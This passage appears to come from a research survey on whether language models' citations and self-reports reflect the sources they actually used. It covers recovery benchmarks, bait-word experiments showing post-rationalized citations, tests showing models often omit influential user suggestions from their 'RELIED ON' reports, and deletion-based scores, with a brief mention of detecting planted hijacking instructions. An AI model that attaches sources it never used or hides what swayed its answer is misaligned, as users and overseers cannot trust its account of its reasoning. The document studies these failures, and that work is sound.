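CiteAlign keeps a passage only if the paper its author cited appears in the top 20 Semantic Scholar results for at least one query built from the passage's own words. The tested systems also use Semantic Scholar, so this filter ensures that every paper is findable. But it also removes passages whose wording has little in common with the cited paper, and those may take the most understanding. The eight-word query in the table is one of the filter's queries, which partly explains why it does so well.

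Accuracy on ordinary citations is therefore probably lower than on CiteAlign. CiteME's filter has the opposite effect because it removes papers that GPT-4o could already identify, so scores on the two benchmarks are not comparable.

The papers may also have been in the models' training data, which is a problem for hiding tests in general. OpenAI's o1-preview identified 38.7% of the CiteME papers without search tools and 61.3% with them. Choi and colleagues looked for signs of memorization in CiteGuard by reading some of its shortest successful runs, and found that the search terms came from the passages. This is only weak evidence against memorization, because a model that had memorized the paper could still search with the passage's words and then pick out the paper by its title.

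Even when the passages are from 2025, the models may have been trained on the papers those passages cite, since a new paper can cite an old and famous one. The comparison of AttriCite with Qwen3-4B is fairly safe from this problem because both have the same original training. But Gemma's lead over GPT-5.4-mini might partly reflect which papers were in each model's training data.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, masked citations in 1,746 papers on language technology and asked six models to restore them from memory, without searching. A bibliographic database had a matching record for 40% to 82% of the models' suggestions, compared with 87% of the original citations. The suggestions leaned towards older and more famous papers, so a model working from memory should do best when the original citation is to an older, well-known paper.

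### When another paper would do

Exact matching gives no credit for a different paper that supports the sentence equally well. To see how often this happens, Choi and colleagues had at least two computer scientists judge whether each suggestion in a sample from CiteGuard was appropriate, meaning that its evidence was at least as strong as the original citation's. The computer scientists agreed with each other 72.7% of the time.

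| Model running CiteGuard | First suggestion matches the author | Annotators accept the first suggestion | Annotators accept one of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.1% | 62.9% | 75.3% |
| Qwen3 | 53.1% | 66.0% | 85.8% |
| Kimi-K2 | 59.7% | 71.6% | 87.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68.1% | 71.6% | 82.6% |

DeepSeek-R1 leads Kimi-K2 by 8 points on exact matching. That lead disappears when suitable alternatives also count as correct, and with five suggestions Kimi-K2 is ahead. The system that scores higher on exact matching may therefore not be the better one at finding suitable sources. The gaps between the columns are approximate because the first column averages five runs and the human judgements come from one run.

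Alternatives made a surprisingly large difference, given that Press and colleagues chose excerpts that were supposed to have only one answer. One excerpt describes training a system by behavioural cloning, which means learning to imitate demonstrations. It cites a 1988 paper on ALVINN, an early self-driving vehicle, while CiteGuard suggested *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* from 2001. The annotators considered both relevant, which seems fair.

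Another example is less convincing. A sentence lists OxfordPets among the image datasets its authors used and cites *Cats and dogs* (2012), the paper that introduced the dataset. CiteGuard suggested *The truth about cats and dogs* (2011), which covers a similar subject but did not introduce the dataset. The instructions may have encouraged leniency, since they were to select every paper "suitable for use as citations", not only those with evidence at least as strong as the original's.

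Plausible alternative sources seem to be less common in CiteAlign, where reviewers found one for 15 of 100 test passages. If AttriCite failed equally often on passages with and without an alternative, about 6% of its attempts would be failures on passages that have one, and in many of those it would have picked something unsuitable anyway. This rough estimate suggests that most of its misses are real failures to find a good source.

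Some of the misses that Choi and colleagues count as errors are debatable. One passage credits FlashAttention, a technique for speeding up language models, with using GPU memory more efficiently, and cites the paper on its second version. AttriCite chose the original paper in all three runs. Choi and colleagues call this a genuine error, but the original paper has "Memory-Efficient" in its title and looks like at least as good a source for the sentence.

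*ReCite* uses a second score that also gives credit for citations a model judge accepts as suitable substitutes. Its best system's F1 rises from 39% under exact matching to 55% on this score. These scores are not comparable with AttriCite's accuracy, because the system also has to work out where the citations belong.

### What a match says about support

A system is unlikely to pick the author's paper out of a huge literature by luck. A match is therefore good evidence that the passage points to that paper, or at least that the paper is an obvious one to cite. It is weaker evidence that the paper supports the passage, because authors also cite papers for other reasons.

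In the masking study by Liu and colleagues, a model judge labelled 21% of the human authors' citations as supporting, 19% as contrasting and 60% as mere mentions. Contrasting citations include work that the author disputes or is trying to improve on. A system that finds such a paper has matched the author's choice without finding evidence for the author's position.

Personal ties also influence which papers authors cite. Where Liu and colleagues could trace the connection between authors, 7% to 10% of human citations went to the authors' own work or that of direct collaborators, compared with less than 2% of the models' suggestions. Some of these human citations will be the best available, but a system can't infer from the passage that an author preferred a colleague's paper to an equally good one.

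Citations supported the text more often in the review of CiteAlign passages. The cited paper directly supported the passage in 68 of 100 cases, partly supported it in 5, and was cited for background in 20. The rate may be higher because the passages were chosen to have a single citation each and to share some wording with the source.

Authors also misreport their sources. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, pooled 46 studies that checked about 32,000 references to sources in medical writing. They estimate that 16.9% were wrong in some way and 8.0% seriously misrepresented the source. The rates might differ in computer science, but an answer key built from authors' citations will contain some such errors.

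These errors can distort a recovery score in either direction. One author in these studies wrote of "42 patients" when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. A system could easily find the source from that sentence, and the benchmark would count the match as a success. Another author claimed that immediate memory is intact in Korsakoff's syndrome and cited sources that never mention the condition. A system that checks for support would reject those sources, and exact matching would mark it wrong.

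Checking support therefore requires separately comparing the sentence with the source, and this step can also go wrong. When Choi and colleagues showed GPT-4o the abstracts of papers that human authors had cited, it accepted only 16% to 17% as support. With the full text, it accepted 36% to 38%. Some rejections were clearly mistakes, such as when it rejected *The IM Algorithm: A variational approach to Information Maximization* as a source for a sentence about "Variational Information Maximization".

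This comparison is most clearly needed when the source stays the same and only the claim changes. In *How Are Citations Wrong?*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a dataset partly by rewriting accurate citing sentences so that they misrepresent their sources. In one example, a finding about analysing sentiment on Twitter becomes a claim about all social media. A system could get full marks on both sentences by recovering the same paper, although the paper supports only the original sentence.

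## Does a recoverable citation show that the model used the source?

A citation can be easy to restore even if the model never used the passage it points to. In the ferry example, the model could have taken "an engine fault" from passage A, or guessed it and attached [A] afterwards. Once the tester hides the marker, the annotator sees the same text and passages in both cases, so the citation gets the same score however careful the annotator is.

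### Is good support still evidence of use?

One could reply that support is at least a clue. A model that reads its sources should cite them better than one that doesn't, so good support would make use more likely without proving it. By Bayes' rule,

odds of use after the check = odds before it × P(pass | used) / P(pass | not used)

where "pass" means that the citation passes some check of support, such as recovery by an annotator. Passing raises the odds only if citations that reflect use pass more often than citations that do not. Post-rationalized citations should pass often, because the model chose the passage for its resemblance to the statement.

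The reply is strongest when a statement contains a detail the model could hardly have guessed. If the ferry answer added that the operator withdrew the ferry in the morning, a match with passage A would be good evidence that the model had read A, or a copy of the same facts elsewhere in the input. But the match would be good evidence because the detail is hard to guess, and a support check does not measure that. "The capital of Germany is Berlin" can have equally good support, and almost any model could write it without reading anything.

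Comparing systems does not justify the reply either, because a good support score does not show when a system chose its citations. In the study by Saxena and colleagues, reviewers preferred citations added after the answer, but the automatic scores were mixed. On ALCE, a benchmark of questions that call for cited answers, the more advanced method of adding citations afterwards supplied 75% of the reference citations, while the method that cited while writing supplied 37%. On FEVER, a collection of factual claims, citing while writing scored higher for correctness (94% against 75%).

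Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested the reply more directly. They took answers that shared a number, often a year, with the retrieved passages. They then replaced that number throughout the passages with a false one and asked again. The model had used the passages if it gave the false number, and had answered from memory if it gave the original. Across six open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, between 1.2% and 15.7% of these claims came from memory. In the four models above 1.5 billion parameters, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory still carried a citation, about the same share as for claims from the passages.

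Entailment scores could not tell the two groups apart. Their AUROC, the chance that a random claim from one group scores higher than a random claim from the other, was between 0.45 and 0.55, where 0.5 is guessing. This is weaker evidence than it seems for Abbas and colleagues' conclusion that support checks are structurally blind to the problem, because they ran the entailment model on the altered passages. For the Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the cited passage contained the claim's number for 96.5% of the cited claims from the passages and none of the 35 claims from memory. Comparing the numbers would have separated the groups almost perfectly, so the result mostly reflects the entailment model's poor ability to check support.

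The conclusion is better supported for the original passages. Abbas and colleagues selected only claims whose number appeared in those passages, so even a perfect check could do little to show whether the model used the passage or relied on memory.

A model can also know a fact and still answer from the passages it is given. The same Qwen model could produce the original number without any passages for 220 of the claims, but it followed the altered passages in 191 of those cases. The rate of answering from memory also rose with the size of the alteration, from 4.6% when the false year was 2 to 5 years off to 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years off, presumably because the model relies less on passages that look wrong. So it is unclear how often the model would rely on memory when the passages agree with it, as they usually do.

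### Provoking post-rationalization

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, the published version of the paper that introduced citation post-rationalization, tried to catch a model in the act. From their definition, which requires both support and causal impact, they derive two conditions that a faithful citation should meet:

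1. If someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should either write something different or reach its statement another way, from other evidence or from memory.
2. Adding irrelevant documents should not change the citation, provided that the answer stays the same.

The first condition is hard to test from outside because, if the answer stays the same after the alteration, the model may have switched to another source, which the condition allows. Wallat and colleagues tested the second condition.

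Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents, on 1,444 questions that people had typed into a search engine. For each question, the model received five Wikipedia passages and wrote an answer with citations. They then copied a cited piece of the answer, typically about four tokens (words or parts of words), to the end of a document that the model had not cited for it, and ran the question again.

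In one case, Wallat and colleagues asked the model who played Apollo Creed in the film *Rocky*, and it answered "Carl Weathers", citing two passages. They then added an article about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, with the words "Carl Weathers" appended. The model gave the same answer and cited the Nixon article alongside the two original passages.

They tried this with three kinds of document. The last column of the table is calculated from their counts, assuming that whenever the original statement did not reappear, the model did not cite the altered document for it.

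| Document that received the words | Cases | Statement came back | Altered document cited | Share of returned statements | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1,344 | 936 | 116 | 12% | 9% |
| Relevant but uncited | 702 | 476 | 273 | 57% | 39% |
| Cited for something else | 829 | 525 | 290 | 55% | 35% |

The 57% figure in the paper's summary is the share of cases in which the model cited the bait document, counting only documents that were relevant but originally uncited and only answers that repeated the original statement. The summary presents it as a finding that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, but the test did not measure how often ordinary citations are unfaithful. The figure is therefore no reason to expect more than half of Command R+'s citations to be unfaithful.

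Citing the bait also doesn't show that the answer came from memory. In the *Rocky* example, the model might have read the answer in the two original passages, cited both faithfully, and then added the Nixon article because the name appeared there. The experiment does show that matching words can be enough for a model to cite a source.

This interpretation assumes that the altered documents don't support the claim. To check, Wallat and colleagues gave the model only the altered document and asked the question again. The model repeated its original statement in 14% to 21% of cases, compared with roughly 30% to 40% when it was given the passages it had originally cited. They take the gap as a sign that most altered documents lack the claim, which is probably right, since the name "Carl Weathers" alone gives no information about *Rocky*. But the low rate for the originally cited passages suggests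 that the check is noisy. It can't rule out that some of the relevant documents became reasonable sources once they contained the missing name.

### A controlled reproduction

Khan and Bhuyan repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller open model, and required every sentence to end with exactly one citation. They copied four consecutive words from a sentence in the model's answer into a passage that the sentence had not cited. In their example, the model writes that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in a Batman film and cites an article about Ledger. When Khan and Bhuyan add "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the answer stays the same but the citation moves to the plot summary, even though the article about Ledger is still there.

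They also added a control to find out how often the model would cite the same passage without the copied words:

attributable rate = P(cites passage | words added) − P(cites passage | no words added)

For a retrieved passage that the model hadn't cited, the second term must be zero. Removing the words restores the original input, and the model gives the original answer again because it always picks its most likely next token. For passages from unrelated questions, Khan and Bhuyan had to measure the term, and it was only 0.2%.

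The control matters most for passages that the model already cites for another sentence. If a citation anywhere in the answer counts, the model cites the altered passage in 79% to 90% of cases. This doesn't show widespread post-rationalization, because Khan and Bhuyan selected passages the model already cited, so the control rate is 100%. Counting only citations attached to the right sentence gives an attributable rate of about 11% to 20%.

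Their main results concern relevant but uncited passages. The table gives the attributable rate for the base model and three search agents. Other researchers had trained these agents from the base model by reinforcement learning, mainly by rewarding correct final answers.

| Dataset | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
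| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth (web pages) | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

The headline figure of one unfaithful citation in seven fits Natural Questions and HAGRID, but pooling the base model's counts from all three Wikipedia datasets gives 145 of 1,123, closer to one in eight. Like the 57%, this rate measures how often adding words to a passage leads the model to cite it. The true share of unfaithful citations could be higher, since a model can answer from memory and still keep its original citation when someone adds words to another passage. It could also be lower, since a citation that moves may have been faithful before. Khan and Bhuyan point out that a model told to answer only from the passages might cite the altered one to follow that instruction, because the words are now in it.

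None of the agents was clearly more faithful than the base model. This is not very surprising, because rewards for correct answers don't depend on whether the model cites the passage it used. R-Search was slightly less faithful on all four datasets, though the difference was statistically significant only on RAGTruth.

The study could reliably detect changes of about 7 percentage points. On Natural Questions that would mean halving the rate, so the study could have missed a smaller improvement. Khan and Bhuyan also tested the agents in an unfamiliar setting, giving them five fixed passages when they had learned to search over several rounds. Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions in this setting. We don't yet know whether the agents cite more faithfully when they do their own searching.

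### Why 57% and 14% are so far apart

The most comparable figures are 57% for Command R+ and 14% for Qwen, both from Natural Questions with relevant but uncited passages. The new control subtracts nothing in this case, so it does not explain the gap.

Part of the gap comes from which cases each study counts. Wallat and colleagues left out cases where the original statement did not reappear. Khan and Bhuyan kept all their cases, having found that the copied words reappear in 60% to 74% of answers even when nobody has added them to a passage. Counting all of Wallat and colleagues' cases lowers their figure from 57% to 39%.

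The citation format probably explains much of the rest. Command R+ cited an average of three documents per statement, so it could add the altered passage and still cite the real source. Qwen could cite only one, so the altered passage had to replace the real source. The copied words also differed. Command R+ marks the exact words that a citation covers, which are often the answer, such as "Carl Weathers". Qwen does not, so Khan and Bhuyan chose the four consecutive words with the most letters, which might leave out the key part of the answer.

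The models and search methods also differed, and no study has varied these factors one at a time, so each rate is best read as a result for a particular model, format and set of questions. Even with the same model and format, the rate for web pages was about a fifth of the rate for Natural Questions.

### Can models report what they used?

Even if the finished text can't show whether a model used a source, the model might be able to report it. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Did the Model Use That?*, mostly with suggestions from users, such as "I think the answer is X, but I'm really not sure." The model answers the question and adds a line beginning "RELIED ON", which names any information the answer depended on or says "none".

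To check whether the suggestion influenced the answer, they ran the question four more times without it. A suggestion counts as influential if the model adopts the suggested answer but gives it at most once in those four runs. It counts as non-influential if the model doesn't adopt the answer, or gives it in at least three of the four runs. They excluded cases where the model adopts the answer and gives it in exactly two. An omission means the model doesn't mention an influential suggestion, and a false attribution means it credits a non-influential one.

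Zhou and colleagues then trained four open models to report more accurately what they relied on. They kept each model's reasoning and answer, replaced the "RELIED ON" line with the correct one according to the reruns, and fine-tuned the model on the result. On their main test set, this cut Qwen3-8B's omissions from 100% to 14%, but false attributions rose from 1% to 14%. The table gives results for a larger set of 1,708 questions, on which they also tested eleven frontier models without extra training.

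| Model | Omissions | False attributions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90% | 2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45% | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini | 29% | 65% |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 94% | 1% |
| Qwen3-8B, after training | 32% | 10% |
| Qwen3-14B, before training | 44% | 19% |
| Qwen3-14B, after training | 26% | 12% |

When a suggestion changed the answer, nine of the eleven frontier models mentioned it in less than a third of cases, so the user would usually not have learned of its influence. This is less alarming because wrong suggestions rarely swayed these models (0.6% to 5.9% of cases on trivia questions).

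A simple rule that credits the suggestion whenever the answer agrees with it does surprisingly well on this test. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on influential and non-influential cases, is between 0.76 and 0.89, compared with 0.85 to 0.90 for the trained models on the main test set. A harder test uses only answers that agree with the suggestion, where the rule is no better than guessing. On that test, training raised Qwen3-8B's score from 0.49 to 0.77, so it had learned something beyond agreement.

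Training a model to acknowledge suggestions in its reasoning did not carry over to the final answers that users see. The acknowledgments in the reasoning scored 0.74, but the final answers stayed at 0.50, which is chance.

Retrieved passages are closer to ordinary citation, and with them the untrained Qwen3-8B made the opposite error. Given a passage that argued for a wrong answer to a science question, the model credited the passage even when it had not affected the answer. Training on four kinds of information, including passages, raised balanced accuracy from 0.66 to between 0.77 and 0.84. Training on user suggestions alone made the model less accurate than it was before training.

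These reports are about dependence, which is narrower than use. If the ferry model would have answered "an engine fault" anyway, "RELIED ON: none" counts as correct, even if the model took the answer from passage A this time. Zhou and colleagues also don't claim that the trained models observe their own internal processes. A model could do well by learning to estimate which answers it would have given without the passages.

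Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, found similar problems in ten models that read both text and images. In one task, the models assigned genres to films from a plot summary and a poster, then stated what genres they would have chosen from each input alone. Javadov and colleagues then ran the models on each input alone. According to the models, the text alone would have led to the same answer in 48.8% of cases. In the actual runs, the text alone led to the same answer and the poster alone did not in only 25.5% of cases.

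Both inputs were needed in 14.3% of cases according to the models' own reports, but in 38% according to the reruns. Both figures exclude films for which the poster alone would also have been enough.

The models were even less accurate about information they had not yet seen. Given only one of the two inputs, they predicted whether the other would change their answer. In the median setting on the film task, they predicted a change for 9.6% of films, but the answer changed for 70.1%. One added or dropped genre counted as a change, though a looser rule only lowered the second figure to 62.9%. The models rarely flagged their input as insufficient, but they were usually right when they did.

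The models did better at locating evidence on a small set of 55 driving questions. Javadov and colleagues split six camera views into two halves, only one of which contained the evidence that annotators had marked. When a model's account named one half as decisive, it was the marked half 97.3% of the time. When the reruns singled out one half, it was the marked half 86.9% of the time. The models' accounts therefore matched the marked evidence more often than their behaviour did. This suggests that a model asked to cite its source may be better at finding a passage that supports the answer than at reporting which passage it depended on.

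### What happens inside the model

van Dort and Heuss looked for the parts of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that decide whether to add a citation. They asked simple questions, such as what the capital of Uganda is, once with a document that gave the answer and once with an unrelated one. They then copied internal activations, the numbers that the model computes at each step, from one run into the other. If copying an activation made the model more likely to open a citation bracket instead of ending the sentence, that activation had a causal role in the decision to cite.

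The decision depended on many components. Disrupting a single one could remove more than 60% of the citing behaviour, but restoring any single one typically brought back only 10% to 30%. Much of the signal came from a match between names. When "Uganda" appears in the document and again in the question, the model's activation at the second mention carries information about the first. Changing that activation could restore or break the citation without any change to the question's wording.

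The model's internal representation of the answer was not among the strongest influences on whether it cited a document. One would expect that representation to be central if the model cited the document because it had taken the answer from it. Strengthening the components involved in citing also restored more than 90% of missing citations, with almost no effect on the accuracy of the answers. Van Dort and Heuss suggest that citing may be a separate process that runs in parallel with answering and relies on shallow cues. This would explain why a few copied words can move a citation without changing the answer.

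The evidence for two separate processes is incomplete, however, because van Dort and Heuss did not trace how the model produces the answer. In a harder test with several documents, strengthening the same components raised the share of correct answers from 55% to 64%, so these components may do more than control citations. The design also favours name matching as an explanation. The unrelated documents were about other subjects, so the model could tell which documents were relevant from the name alone. Testing it with a document that mentions Uganda but doesn't name the capital would show whether it checks for more than the name.

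## What does it mean if the answer survives without the cited span?

In a deletion test, the tester removes the cited span and asks the question again. If the model in the ferry example still answers "an engine fault" without passage A, it did not need A to reach that answer. This doesn't prove the citation wrong, because the model may have used A the first time, and A still supports the answer. If the answer changes, that is evidence that the model used the span.

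Asking the question only once after hiding the span is a crude test. A model that always gives its most likely answer will repeat it even if hiding the span has lowered that answer's probability from 0.9 to 0.6. If the model samples its answers, it may give a different one even when nothing is hidden. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on models' explanations of their own answers, argues that tests should allow for this randomness and not treat a single run as conclusive. Testers can repeat the question several times, as Zhou and colleagues did with user suggestions. If they have access to the model's probabilities, they can also measure how far the probability of the original answer falls.

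### Measuring necessity and sufficiency

The standard scores come from ERASER, the benchmark for explanations that quote the input. Let x be the full input, E the quoted text, and m the probability that the model assigns to its original answer. DeYoung and colleagues define

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without E)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(E alone)

Comprehensiveness measures whether the quoted text is necessary. The score is high if the model loses confidence without that text, and negative if the model becomes more confident. For sufficiency, a low score is better, because it means the quoted text alone preserves most of the model's confidence.

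Deleting almost any text can lower a model's confidence, so DeYoung and colleagues also scored words picked at random. On film reviews, deleting random words lowered the model's confidence by 0.058 on average, while deleting the words chosen by the best of three explanation methods lowered it by 0.187. A comprehensiveness of 0.05 would therefore mean very little on this dataset.

In one test, the cited text looked like good evidence, but the model didn't rely on it. On reports of medical trials, one method ranked words by the model's attention weights, which control how strongly it draws on each word. The ranking matched the evidence doctors had marked far better than a random ranking (0.51 against 0.01, where 1 is a perfect match), yet deleting the top words left the model's confidence almost unchanged. The model performed poorly on this task, so the result may not carry over to better models.

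Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, adapted the two scores to citations in generated text. For a response r, a context C containing everything the model has to read, and cited sentences E, they use

necessity = log p(r | C) − log p(r | C without E)

sufficiency = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C)

Suppose that the ferry model gives "an engine fault" a probability of 0.5 with all three passages, 0.1 without A, and 0.4 with A alone. With natural logarithms,

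necessity = log 0.5 − log 0.1 ≈ 1.61

sufficiency = log 0.4 − log 0.5 ≈ −0.22

and the sum is about 1.39. The answer is five times as likely with A in the context as without it, and A alone preserves four-fifths of its probability. ERASER's formulas give 0.4 and 0.1 for the same case. Sufficiency has the opposite sign in the two systems, so a higher score is better in SelfCite and worse in ERASER.

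The logarithms also make SelfCite's scores depend on ratios of probabilities. A fall from 0.5 to 0.1 counts the same as a fall from 0.005 to 0.001. This suits long statements, since the probability of any exact sentence is tiny even when the model assigns high probability to the facts in it.

### Reading the two scores together

An answer can survive the deletion of either a good or a bad citation, and the sufficiency score helps to tell the two apart. The table gives four constructed versions of the ferry case, and in each the probability with all three passages is 0.5.

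| Necessity | Sufficiency | Without A | With A alone | Sum of scores | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (1.61) | High (−0.22) | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.39 | The model needed A, and A was nearly enough |
| High (1.61) | Low (−1.61) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | The model needed A together with something else |
| Low (0) | High (0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | A was enough, but the model could do without it |
| Low (0) | Low (−1.61) | 0.5 | 0.1 | −1.61 | The model neither needed A nor could rely on it alone |

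High necessity with low sufficiency usually means the citation is incomplete. If the question were which sailing the operator cancelled first, the model would need passage A for the time of the fault and the timetable for the sailings. A citation to A alone would leave out the timetable.

When necessity is low and sufficiency is high, the answer survives because the model has another route to it, such as a copy of the fact in another passage or its own memory. The citation may still be good for a reader who wants to check the answer, but it could also be a post-rationalization, and we can't tell which from these two scores. High sufficiency might not reflect the content of A, because a model that already knows the answer will give it no matter which passage is left. Another run with no passages would show how much of the 0.5 comes from memory.

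If both scores are low, the citation is probably wrong. We would expect this result if the model had cited the timetable as evidence for the engine fault. There is no natural boundary between high and low scores, so any cut-off is partly arbitrary.

### Using deletion to train better citations

SelfCite turns the scores into a reward by adding them. The full-context term cancels, which leaves

reward = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C without E)

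This is easy to compute, but it loses information. The two middle rows of the table both get a reward of 0, although one citation is incomplete and the other is dispensable.

Chuang and colleagues started from LongCite-8B, a version of Llama-3.1-8B that other researchers had trained to cite single sentences. For each statement, the model generated ten sets of citations, about five of them distinct on average, and the method kept the set with the highest reward. One statement drew on sentences 302, 303 and 306 of a government report. The model's first set, which missed 302 and included an irrelevant sentence, had a reward of 0.547, compared with 0.578 for the correct set.

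They then trained the model to prefer the selected citations over its original ones, using 2,000 pairs of documents and questions and no human labels. On LongBench-Cite, a benchmark of questions about long documents, selection alone raised the average citation F1 from 73.8 to 77.5. Training alone raised it to 77.9, and combining the two raised it to 79.1. Claude Citations, a commercial service that ran on a much larger model, scored 81.3.

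The reward tends to favour long citations, which is a weakness when it is used for training. Removing more text usually makes the answer less likely, and keeping more text usually makes it more likely. In the ferry example, suppose the model gives "an engine fault" a probability of 0.1 with no passages. Citing all three passages would then earn log 0.5 − log 0.1, or 1.61, which is more than the 1.39 for citing A alone.

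Chuang and colleagues limited this by excluding very long citations and by padding the rejected citations with random nearby sentences, so that the model could not learn simply to cite more. On the multi-document questions of HotpotQA, training without the padding lowered F1 from 64.1 to 60.5 and lengthened the average citation from 84 to 153 tokens, while training with it raised F1 to 71.5. When they used 8,000 training examples instead of 2,000, citations grew long again, averaging 195 tokens, and F1 fell back to 64.4.

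The benchmark scores measure support, since GPT-4o judged whether the cited sentences backed each statement. So the results show that choosing citations by what the model needs also tends to produce citations that support the text. They don't establish that the trained model cites what it used. A direct test would measure, before and after training, how much the model needs the sentences it cites, using documents it had not seen.

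### Finding the passages that mattered

SelfCite scores citations that the model has already proposed. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) estimates the influence of every sentence in the context without using the model's own citations. Measuring this by deleting one sentence at a time would take one run per sentence, and the Wikipedia articles in one of the paper's datasets average 166 sentences.

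ContextCite instead deletes many sentences at once. Each run keeps or drops every sentence at random and records the probability p that the model gives to its original response. After a few dozen runs, the method fits the equation

log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

where vᵢ is 1 if sentence i was present and 0 if not, and d is the number of sentences. The left side is the log-odds of the response, which can take any value, whereas a probability cannot leave the range from 0 to 1. Each weight wᵢ estimates how much sentence i raises the log-odds, and b is the estimate with no sentences at all. The fitting procedure, called LASSO, pushes most weights to zero, so a few dozen runs can be enough for a hundred sentences.

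This works only if few sentences matter, which seems to be the usual case. On questions from Natural Questions, 95% of the statements Llama-3-8B wrote had at most six source sentences whose removal changed the statement's probability by a factor of two or more. In one example, the model answered a question about January weather in Antarctica from an article of 98 sentences. After 32 runs, ContextCite gave weights of 58.1 and 33.9 to two sentences about temperatures and 3.06 to the next highest. The effect of removing both sentences was about the sum of their separate effects, as the equation assumes. The assumption fails when two passages state the same fact, because removing only one of them changes little.

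ContextCite identifies the passages that caused an answer, whether or not they support it. It should therefore point to passage A even if the ferry model had garbled it into "a fire in the engine room", and a reader could then see the mistake. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used the method to help Llama-3-8B check its own answers. The model was better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones when given only the most influential sentences instead of the whole context, though the gain was at most about 5%. The method did much better at finding planted instructions meant to hijack the model, which it ranked as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

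Chuang and colleagues also ran ContextCite on their benchmark. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an average F1 of 19.7 when it wrote its own citations and 68.9 when ContextCite chose them using 256 runs per response. The model's trouble with the citation format may explain some of the gap, but the gap suggests that a model can draw on suitable sentences and still be bad at naming them.

### Withholding answers that do not depend on the evidence

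A deletion test can also run while a system is in use. EVICT (Kotte, 2026) does this for vision-language models, which read images as well as text. According to *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026), the model answers a question about a document and marks the region that contains its evidence. EVICT then hides that region and asks again. If the answer stays the same, the system abstains, on the theory that an answer that doesn't depend on its evidence may be a guess.

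For a scanned notice about the ferry, the model might draw a box around the line reporting the engine fault. EVICT would cover that line and withhold the answer from the user if the model still answered "an engine fault". Withholding it makes sense if the model was guessing, but the answer would have been right. Kotte reports that the test is unsuitable for questions about charts, where most answers that survive the masking are correct.

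Yuan and colleagues estimated how often the rule would discard correct answers if the model always marked the right region. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, about 16% of correct answers survived the masking even though annotators had found the fact nowhere else in the input. The rate was far higher when the input contained other copies of the fact. In practice the model often marks the wrong region, and only 18% of its 99 usable boxes overlapped any place where the fact appeared. Hiding the wrong part of a page will usually leave the answer unchanged, so a system using this model would abstain mostly because the model marks regions inaccurately. Abstaining would still be a fair judgment of the citation, but it would be a poor indicator of whether the answer is right.

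*Look Again Before You Abstain* (2026) replaces the yes-or-no comparison with a score that measures how far a claim's average log-probability per token falls when the relevant region is blacked out. The system uses such scores to decide whether to answer, gather more visual evidence or abstain. For claims about left and right, it mirrors the image instead. Mirroring swaps left and right, so the probability of the claim that a cup is to the left of a plate should fall if the claim is correct and rise if it is wrong. This test can therefore give evidence about whether the claim is correct, as well as whether it depends on the image.

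Covering part of an image may disturb a model whatever that part contains. *Evidence-RL* (2026), a training method for visual reasoning, therefore compares the proposed evidence region with other regions of the same size. The model gets a high reward only if hiding the evidence region weakens the answer more than hiding the others does. These other regions serve the same purpose as ERASER's random words. EVICT's rule, as described, has no such comparison.

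### Keeping only the cited evidence

The converse test hides everything except the cited region and checks whether the model can still answer. *Spatially Grounded Explanations in Vision–Language Models for Document Visual Question Answering* (Hormazábal, Cerezo-Costas and Karatzas, 2025) describes a system based on this test. A small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, first explains in words where the answer is on the page. Three other models then compare the explanation with each cell of a grid laid over the page and select the 30% of cells that match best. The system blacks out the rest, and Qwen2.5-VL-3B answers from what is left, without seeing its explanation.

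With 50 cells and a margin of 15% around the selected area, the model gave exactly the right answer to 74.5% of the questions, compared with 71.2% when it saw the whole page. Without the margin, it got only 66.7% right, probably because some answers lay across the edge of a cell. So the explanations usually led to a region that contained enough information to answer the question. A comparison with accuracy on a random 30% of cells would make the result more informative, since the model would answer some questions correctly from those too.

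In this setup, the model cannot read the hidden cells, so its second answer cannot depend on them. The setup gives weaker evidence about the first answer, the one the model would have given from the whole page. Hormazábal and colleagues also rely on the three matching models to turn the explanation into a region, so a failure could come from the matching rather than the explanation.

*SciEGQA* (2025), a dataset of questions about scientific documents, avoids that step by having the tested model draw the boxes itself. A separate model, the same for every system tested, then answers from the cropped regions, so the test can compare how well models locate evidence without also comparing how well they reason. But because a different model answers, the test measures whether the region contains enough information. This is closer to testing whether the region supports the answer than whether the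 tested model used it.

### Do models cite what they need?

In early work on this question, *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024), models classified a text and then listed the words they had needed to do so. The researchers replaced those words with a redaction mark and asked the model to classify the text again in a new chat, with "unknown" as a possible answer. If the list was right, the model should no longer have been able to classify the text. In a variant, the model itself redacted the text.

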